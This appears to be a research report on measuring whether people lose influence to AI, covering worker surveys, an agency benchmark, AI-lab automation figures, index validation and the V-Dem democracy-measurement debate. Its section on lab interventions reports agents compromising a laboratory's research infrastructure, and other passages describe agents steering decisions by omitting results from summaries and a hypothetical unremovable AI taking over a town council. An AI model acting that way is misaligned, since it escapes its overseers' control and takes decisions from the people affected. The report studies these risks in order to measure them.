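*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) asked workers how much human involvement they wanted in their own jobs. Its Human Agency Scale has five levels. At level 1, AI does the task alone. At level 3, the person and the AI are equal partners, and at level 5, the AI can't do the task without continuous human involvement.

In the study, 1,500 workers rated tasks from their own occupations, and 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement the technology required. The ratings covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. In 47 of those occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

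Despite its name, the scale measures something closer to participation than to agency or influence. A call-centre worker who reads from a script is continuously involved but has no say over what callers hear. The surveyed workers' answers are still useful because they record what people want, which most data on AI use leave out.

The study does not include the level of human involvement that employers go on to adopt. Suppose workers want level 4 for handling complaints and level 2 for scheduling, while experts think level 2 is enough for both. An employer that adopts level 4 for complaints and level 2 for scheduling matches what workers want, while one that adopts level 2 for both matches what experts think the technology allows. With data on enough tasks and employers, a researcher could estimate how strongly the adopted level depends on workers' wishes, holding the experts' ratings constant.

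That estimate could still be misleading if employers keep people handling complaints because customers insist on it. A second round of the survey would let researchers check whether employers changed their arrangements after workers changed their minds. The experts' ratings need updating anyway, because AI has improved so much since 2025. The workers' original answers are worth keeping as a baseline because they date from before most people had worked with AI agents.

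### A benchmark that tests models

HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon et al., 2025) tests AI models, not people. It covers six kinds of behaviour: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Language models write the simulated users' messages and score the replies. Support for human agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

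These scores can help a developer compare two versions of an assistant. They can't show whether people have more influence in a society that uses the better version, even over the decisions they discuss with it. For example, a tenant's assistant may leave the choice of flat to her, but this gives her little influence over where she lives if every landlord's screening system rejects her.

Some of the behaviours may even conflict with the working definition of influence. If someone asks an assistant to choose between two jobs for her and it gives her a list of questions to think about, she has not received what she wanted. The assistant may be right to refuse, since she may need to keep the habit of making such choices. But that argument concerns her long-term capacity to decide, and a single reply provides no evidence about that capacity.

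Researchers would need to know what real users do after the assistant replies before they could treat the benchmark as evidence about influence. They could randomly assign people a high-scoring or a low-scoring assistant for several months, then check which group's decisions better fit the values its members had stated beforehand. The study of real Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues shows how often some of the relevant situations arise, but it doesn't make this comparison.

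### Who sets the direction at AI laboratories?

AI laboratories are a useful test case because they delegate an unusual amount of their own work to AI and have begun to publish figures on it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, the code that runs in its products. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the laboratory's safety report on the model of that name, concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research but that "humans remain involved."

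Someone who chooses what a program should do and someone who corrects one line of it can both count as involved. The 88% figure can therefore change without any change in people's influence, and it can stay at 88% even if they lose all of it. Three versions of a hypothetical laboratory illustrate this.

| Laboratory | Code changes per week | Changes with human involvement | Share | Who chooses the projects |
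|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 880 | 88% | People |
| Agents add 1,000 routine updates | 2,000 | 880 | 44% | People |
| Agents choose the projects and people help to carry them out | 1,000 | 880 | 88% | Agents |

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

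These are percentages of the tasks that researchers gave to agents. Someone had already decided that each task was worth doing, and an agent that finishes one unaided may be doing exactly what that person wanted. The remaining 54% doesn't measure human influence either, because it includes tasks that the agents failed. The success rate also depends on what people choose to delegate. If agents complete 46 of 100 tasks, and researchers then add 100 harder tasks and agents complete 20 of those, the rate falls to 33% even though agents are doing more of the work.

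An earlier OpenAI report, from September 2026, is more relevant to who directs research. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text. OpenAI also stated that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the field similarly, but adds that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects.

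The amount of text is a poor guide to who decides, because an instruction as short as "Train the larger model" may commit months of computing power. Agents can also influence a decision without doing any planning. For instance, they may summarise the experiments that managers rely on to decide, and leaving a promising result out of a summary is a form of agenda control.

Those who carry out the work can also influence its direction. AISI points out that as AI does a greater share of the work, each generation of AI shapes the next more. Agents that build training data and write tests make thousands of small choices that aren't on any list of priorities. Together, these choices could affect the next model's behavior more than some of the decisions that managers debate.

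The data from both companies don't include where each project and each option came from. A laboratory could keep dated records of proposals and their alternatives. It could also withhold the agents' rankings from managers for a random half of minor funding decisions. If managers chose very different projects without the rankings, the agents would be influencing the direction of research, even if people approved every project.

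### When people changed course

OpenAI's September report also describes what happened when its managers intervened. In July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down its training service and paused for two weeks reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions on a model called Astra because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. A 17.2% rise in the allocation to other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

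This episode is better evidence of influence than the 88% or 46% figures, because people changed a decision and a measurable outcome changed soon afterwards. It shows that managers could redirect computing power from one model to others, but leaves open whether they could have reduced the total, since the August restrictions applied only to Astra. There was no comparison group, so other events that week may have contributed to the shift.

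In this case, OpenAI's managers held the influence. OpenAI writes that whether and how to proceed with AI that improves itself must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", but none of its figures measures the public's influence. Measuring it would require a study of how much the laboratories' research priorities respond to public opinion.

### How much can people still check?

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every employee hour. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. Neither ratio shows that people have lost influence, just as a manager doesn't lose influence by going from one assistant to six.

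Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An employee who works 40 hours a week and spends five of them reading would see only a quarter of it. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees respond by building tools to monitor the agents. These tools may catch the most important problems or hide them.

To find out whether the unread material matters, a company could ask employees to read a random sample of it and record what they would have changed. If an employee would have changed 1 of 50 outputs, the unread work reflects her wishes quite well. If she would have changed 20, she has lost much of her influence over it, even though her override rate on the outputs she normally reads may show no problem.

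### What interviews can add

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends using interviews alongside adoption figures, and some interviews have already been done. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. The report discusses top-down automation separately from bottom-up experimentation. Usage logs could look the same in both cases, but staff plausibly have more influence over AI's role when they start the experiments themselves.

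Interviews can also supplement internal records. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR combined data on models, computing power and staffing with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. A similar study could examine who directs the work instead of how fast it progresses. It could ask employees who proposed their last three projects and when they last rejected an agent's plan, then check the answers against dated records.

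The records matter because people can be wrong about their own influence. The forum post lists self-reports as a possible sign of disempowerment, but the drivers felt more in control when they reacted more slowly. It also lists being less able to predict what a system will do. For example, an artist can make the particular picture they have in mind, whereas prompting an image generator is more like choosing among pictures that someone else has made.

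An interviewer could test this by asking people to describe the result they expect before an agent starts work. Accurate predictions alone wouldn't show that people have influence, since a clerk may know exactly which claims a rigid system will refuse and have no way to get them approved.

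## How could an index of human influence be shown to be valid?

Voting power, responsiveness slopes, override rates and usage data can give conflicting results about whether people are losing influence. An index that combined some of them would produce a number every year, even if the number was meaningless. Its designers would have to show that the index tracked influence, which nobody can observe directly.

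### From a concept to a score

Social scientists distinguish four levels when they check such measures. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word. For "influence", that includes taking part, being in control and having leverage over an employer. The *systematised concept* is the one meaning a researcher adopts, such as the working definition of influence. An *indicator* is a procedure for scoring that concept, such as a regression of library hours on what residents say they want. The *scores* are the results, such as a slope of 0.5 in one county and 0.2 in another.

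People who dispute a score may be arguing about different levels. One critic might say that a score of 0.5 is too high because the survey missed residents without telephones. Validation can settle this dispute, because a survey that included those residents could show whether she is right. Another critic might say that the score is too high because residents never attend council meetings. He rejects the systematised concept, so validation can't settle his dispute, however good the survey is.

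AI researchers often skip the second level. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how Wallach and colleagues applied the four levels to AI benchmarks. It also cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had either a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or none at all, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Jacobs and Wallach had found a similar problem in measures of fairness. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), these routinely measured something other than their stated target.

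### Four kinds of evidence

*Content validity* is the degree to which an indicator covers the whole concept and nothing else. Several well-known measures of democracy lacked it. They were based on definitions that required universal suffrage, but Pamela Paxton pointed out in 2000 that their indicators covered only whether men could vote. An index of residents' influence would also lack content validity if it covered the budget but not planning permission, or if it included life expectancy, which is not a form of influence.

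*Convergent validity* is agreement between different indicators of the same concept. A county could rank its 50 towns by the slope relating library hours to residents' wishes, and again by how much each council changes the hours after seeing the results of a surprise survey. If both indicators measure residents' influence, the rankings should be similar.

An index has *discriminant validity* if it is not closely related to measures of something else. If an influence index had a 0.95 correlation with average income, it would probably be measuring wealth. In 1980 Kenneth Bollen used this kind of evidence to argue that voter turnout measures participation, not democracy, because turnout correlated only weakly with other indicators of democracy.

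An index has *predictive validity* if its scores predict something that human influence should affect. For example, if residents change their minds next year, policies should change too in towns that scored high, but stay much the same in towns that scored low.

No single test is enough to show that an index of human influence is valid. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers should test a measure against a network of expectations about how the thing it is meant to measure relates to other things. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) compares this to a statistical problem in which each assumption rules out some answers, but no single assumption narrows them to one.

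For example, a researcher might ask an AI model to draft 40 rules for scoring how often council minutes show residents changing a decision. She keeps the 22 whose scores rise when towns gain the right to force a referendum. She then drops the rules that simply track how rich a town is, which leaves 13, and those that don't give a town similar scores in consecutive months, which leaves nine. If all nine show influence falling since 2024, the finding doesn't depend on which of them she uses. If five show a fall and four a rise, she doesn't have a finding yet. The method also relies on her being right about how a valid score should behave. If the referendum right had no effect on residents' influence, she may have discarded the best rules at the first step.

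Testing a measure matters more now that AI can produce new ones almost for free. Dell and Rambachan cite a study that repeated annotation tasks from 21 published papers, in which rewording the prompts a few times could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant. Agreement between several AI models is weak evidence that a measure is valid, because models with similar designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes and can therefore agree on what Caban calls "a distorted signal."

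Dell and Rambachan recommend that people score a random sample by an explicit rule and use it to correct the AI's results. Suppose a model classifies 30% of 10,000 council decisions as changed by residents. In a random sample of 400 of those decisions, the model's figure is 28% and trained readers' is 21%. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 23% for all the decisions. The correction works whatever causes the model's errors, but it treats the readers' judgement as correct. If the readers become stricter every year, the corrected figure will fall even if nothing has changed in the councils.

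### Has democracy declined?

Political scientists have debated whether measures of democracy are valid. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries. It reported that by 2022 the average person's level of democracy had fallen back to where it was in 1986. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng asked whether democracy had actually declined or experts had changed how they rated it.

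They looked for evidence that required less judgement. Leaders who undermine democracy usually want to stay in power, so if they were succeeding, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. But ruling parties had kept losing at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times. In 60 of those cases they seriously tried to stay on, and in 34 they succeeded, with no clear trend. Evidence on the press was mixed, because governments had jailed more journalists since about 2000 but murders of journalists had fallen since about 2008.

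Little and Meng combined 12 indicators, mostly about elections and limits on leaders, into an index. After 2000, the index generally kept rising slowly, while the experts' scores fell modestly. When they weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, but that decline depended heavily on India and China.

Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only experts can detect. Little and Meng doubt that this explains everything, because subtler methods, if they worked, should still have won leaders more elections. They think experts probably became harsher as news coverage of democratic decline increased.

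### How V-Dem adjusts for strict experts

V-Dem knows that experts use its scales differently. For instance, about five experts rate each country's freedom from political killings in each year, from 0 ("not respected") to 4 ("fully respected"). One expert may choose "mostly respected" where another would choose "fully respected" for the same conditions.

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, assume that each country has a true level *z*, which an expert perceives with some error. The expert gives rating *k* if the perceived level lies between two personal thresholds, τₖ₋₁ and τₖ. The probability of that rating is

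P(rating = k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, and σ is the size of the expert's typical error. The model estimates σ and the thresholds for each expert, so it can give less weight to unreliable experts and adjust for strict ones. To compare experts from different countries, V-Dem has some of them rate a second country. Since 2016 it has also asked experts to rate *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary countries.

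Suppose a country's true level is 1.2. One expert gives the top rating to anything above 1.0 and another to anything above 1.5, so they disagree. Once the model has estimated their thresholds, the two ratings are consistent and place the level between 1.0 and 1.5. Ten years later, the country's level is the same, but both experts have raised their thresholds by 0.5. The first expert no longer gives it the top rating. The model still uses 1.0 as her threshold, so it estimates that the country's level has fallen below 1.0.

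V-Dem's margins of error would not reveal this mistake. V-Dem's *Methodology* treats a change as real when the intervals around two scores don't overlap. These intervals are wide when experts disagree, but they don't widen when the experts' ratings drift together.

### The reply from V-Dem

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues concede in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the model probably couldn't correct for it if all of a country's experts became stricter together. They call this drift "bad-vibes bias" and looked for traces of it.

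Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's index of electoral democracy fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Scores for freedom of expression and civil society fell more often than scores for elections. If the experts who rate countries had become more pessimistic in general, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. Pessimistic experts might also have lowered their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any past rating in 2019 or later, and those who did were not consistently more negative.

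These results count against a crude version of the bias, but a subtler one could still be present. If every expert raised their thresholds slightly, ratings would change only in countries already close to a threshold, so a shared drift could still produce uneven declines. Standards can also drift more on vague questions than on questions about vote buying. And an expert whose standards rise gradually may never think to revise her answers from five years ago.

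Knutsen and colleagues' criticisms of Little and Meng's index are more damaging. On its seven-point scale for competition in legislative elections, the lowest five points all describe elections in which the opposition wins no seats. A government could therefore do a lot of harm to a healthy democracy without losing a point on this scale. In 43% of cases, at least a quarter of the indicators are missing. Recording even "objective" facts requires judgement. In one of the election datasets, two coders agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% on the question they agreed on least.

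The two indices also fail a test of convergent validity. Their correlation is 0.56 among countries that score below 0.4 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 scale, but only 0.16 among the rest. Little and Meng's index therefore predicts V-Dem's scores poorly in the more democratic countries, where a slow decline would be hardest to see.

Freedom House, an American organisation whose ratings also show a decline, covers civil liberties as well as elections. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia, 2024) disputed the suggestion that an American media echo chamber had swayed Freedom House's analysts. *Towards a unified approach to research on democratic backsliding* (Jee, Lueders and Myrick, 2022) reviewed more than 100 studies and attributed much of the confusion to inconsistent definitions of democracy. Part of the dispute is therefore about the systematised concept.

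*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) took an intermediate approach, using observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices. The predicted scores began to fall later, and fell less, than some of the original scores, so the average level of democracy had either stagnated or declined modestly. Two of the four researchers had also signed V-Dem's reply, which makes the result more persuasive. Little and Meng's final response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), stated that all sides agreed that democracy was declining in at least some countries.

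### What to do about drifting standards

Experts judging whether people were losing influence to AI would face the same problem more severely, because the change may be slow, the subject is constantly in the news, and their judgments could not be checked against anything like an election result.

Fixed vignettes would help detect changes in how strictly experts score. Each year, experts could score the same descriptions of imaginary councils, mixed with new ones so that they didn't repeat last year's answers. If the average score for an unchanged description fell from 6 to 5 out of 10, the experts would have become stricter, and researchers could add a point back to the scores for real cases. V-Dem uses vignettes mainly to compare experts with one another, and it replaces those that work badly. An index of human influence would need to keep some vignettes unchanged for decades.

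Vignettes can't detect a change in how much experts know. Little and Meng cite Christopher Fariss's argument that human rights groups became better at finding abuses, which made governments look worse even where their conduct hadn't changed. Reporting on AI failures could improve in the same way. To guard against this, researchers could give experts the same kinds of documents for every year, such as a random sample of 20 council decisions with their minutes.

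Researchers should also keep observable records alongside the ratings. Democratic Erosion's (2025) guide to such measures warns that subjective measures are more open to bias, while objective ones can miss what is hard to measure. If expert scores fell while decisions kept changing with residents' wishes, researchers would have reason to doubt the experts' judgment. They would also have to check that their records included the important decisions.

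### Do indicators reflect influence or make it up?

Some indicators, which methodologists call *reflective*, are effects of the thing they measure. If councillors stop paying attention to AI-drafted budgets, they will probably catch fewer planted errors, ask fewer questions and propose fewer amendments. These indicators should correlate because they have a common cause, and dropping one makes little difference.

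Other indicators, called *formative*, are parts of the thing they measure. For example, residents' influence over their town consists of their influence over taxes, schools and policing. Formative indicators needn't correlate, since residents may have a lot of influence over schools and none over the police. Dropping policing would change what the index measures, even if it correlated only weakly with the others.

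V-Dem's index of electoral democracy uses both approaches. For components such as clean elections, Knutsen and colleagues use a statistical model to look for a common factor behind several expert ratings. They combine the five components by a fixed formula, which averages an additive index and a multiplicative one.

The formula determines how far a gain in one component can make up for a loss in another, for example if AI made public services much more responsive to residents while lawmaking became less so.

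| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over public services | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Influence over lawmaking | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic mean, lawmaking counts three times as much | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Geometric mean, lawmaking counts three times as much | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Of the four, only the arithmetic mean with equal weights rises. It treats the components as substitutes, so a gain of 0.1 in services always cancels a loss of 0.1 in lawmaking. The geometric mean, which with equal weights is the square root of the product of the two components, makes substitution harder as a component approaches zero. If influence over lawmaking fell again, from 0.2 to 0.1, influence over services would have to double from 0.9 to 1.8 to compensate, but the scale ends at 1.

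Weighting components equally is also a choice. In Little and Meng's index, a country loses as much for having no term limits as it would for denying everyone the vote. Little and Meng intended the index only as a summary of trends, but Knutsen and colleagues reasonably object that term limits and the right to vote aren't equally important to democracy. They would multiply components when each is necessary for a high score. Influence over lawmaking is a good candidate for a necessary component, because legislators can change the rules for everything else.

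A drawback of multiplication is that small errors near zero have large effects. Few surveys could distinguish an influence over lawmaking of 0.01 from one of 0.05, but if influence over services is 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.09 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

### When an indicator changes its meaning

An indicator that is valid today can become misleading within five years. Kulveit and colleagues proposed using the complexity of legislation to indicate how hard laws are for people to follow. Complexity becomes a weaker indicator if anyone can ask an AI system to explain a 900-page bill accurately. Similarly, the number of comments on a planning application used to show roughly how many residents cared enough to write, but one resident with an AI agent can now send a thousand.

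People also adapt to being measured. Knutsen and colleagues describe a test for election fraud that looks for unnatural patterns in the digits of reported results. Once researchers publicised it, officials could avoid detection by inventing numbers that looked more random. Branford and Kraft describe developers tailoring AI systems to well-known benchmarks. An agency that had to report its override rate could likewise tell staff to override a few trivial recommendations each week.

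Researchers should keep checking indicators that are easy to collect against more demanding tests. Suppose that in 2026, councils that override more than 5% of AI recommendations catch 80% of planted errors, while other councils catch 30%. If both groups catch 50% in 2030, the override rate no longer measures attention, and researchers should drop it from the index or reinterpret it from that year on.

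### Four known cases

Another way to test a measure is to apply it to cases where the right answer is already clear. Caban reports that AI agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark. That test was clearly flawed, whatever theory of agency one holds. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recommends assembling cases that experts agree are high, low or borderline before relying on any new measure of a social concept.

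Validating an index of human influence could start with four changes to a town of 1,000 adults. Before the changes, 700 of the adults can vote, and their elected council carefully reads budgets that an AI system has drafted.

- *Extended franchise*: the other 300 adults gain the vote. The index should rise.
- *Benevolent takeover*: an AI system that nobody can remove replaces the council and does what is good for residents, whatever they ask for. The index should fall.
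- *New tool*: the council gets an AI system that does more of the work and carries out its instructions exactly. The index should not fall.
- *Rubber stamp*: the councillors stop reading the drafts, which ignore residents' wishes, and approve them all. The index should fall.

The verdicts in the table are the report's own analysis, not published findings.

| Measure | Extended franchise | Benevolent takeover | New tool | Rubber stamp |
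|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the work | Wrong: no change | Right: falls | Wrong: falls | Wrong: little change |
| Voting power, averaged over all adults | Right: rises | Right: falls to zero | Right: no change | Wrong: no change |
| Match between policy and wishes | Depends on whether the new voters want something different | Wrong: may rise | Right: no fall | Unreliable: drafts may match by luck |
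| Responsiveness slope | Partly right: rises for the new voters, perhaps not overall | Right: falls, if wishes vary separately from needs | Right: no fall | Right: falls |
| Goal-range power of individuals | Right, but only just | Wrong: may rise | Right: no fall | Depends on how the model treats habits |
| Override rate | Wrong: no change | Right: falls to zero | Wrong: may fall | Right: falls |
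| Share of planted errors caught | Wrong: no change | Right: falls to zero | Right: no fall | Right: falls |

Some results depend on who is included in the average. By Penrose's formula, expanding the franchise raises average voting power across all 1,000 adults from 0.021 to 0.025. The average across voters only falls from 0.030 to 0.025, so an analyst who left out the people without a vote would wrongly conclude that influence had fallen.

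Goal-range power gives the most surprising result. If an election between two policies is as unpredictable as a coin toss, each adult has about −0.9 bits of power over the outcome, and extending the franchise adds only about 0.01 bits on average. If the AI system then takes over and makes one policy certain, everyone's score rises to 0 bits, because the measure is higher when the outcome is more predictable. The loss of human influence shows up only in the electorate's power as a group, which falls from 1 bit to 0.

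The verdict on the benevolent takeover depends on the AI system ignoring what residents ask for. If the system followed their wishes, the responsiveness slope would stay high, as it should under the working definition.

No measure is right in all four cases. But in each case where the index should move, at least one of voting power, the responsiveness slope and planted errors moves the right way, and none of the three moves the wrong way in any case. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it is easy to choose measures that fit cases one has already seen. Dell and Rambachan similarly argue that when AI generates hypotheses from data, researchers should test them on different data.

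A fifth case, the three library towns where a chatbot changed what residents wanted, shows why. The responsiveness slope doubled there while residents lost their influence. Voting power and the share of planted errors caught can stay the same in such a case, so an index built from these three measures would rise. To pass this test, the index would have to correct for the chatbot's effect on what residents want.

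Imaginary cases can show that a measure fails in principle, but not whether it would detect a real change in noisy data. Researchers need historical cases to test that. In 1983, for example, Australia ended First Nations citizens' exemption from compulsory electoral enrolment, which should have made policy more responsive to their preferences. If suitable surveys exist from before and after the reform, researchers could check whether the measure shows this change. If it doesn't, either the measure is too crude to detect the reform's effect or the reform achieved less than people assume.
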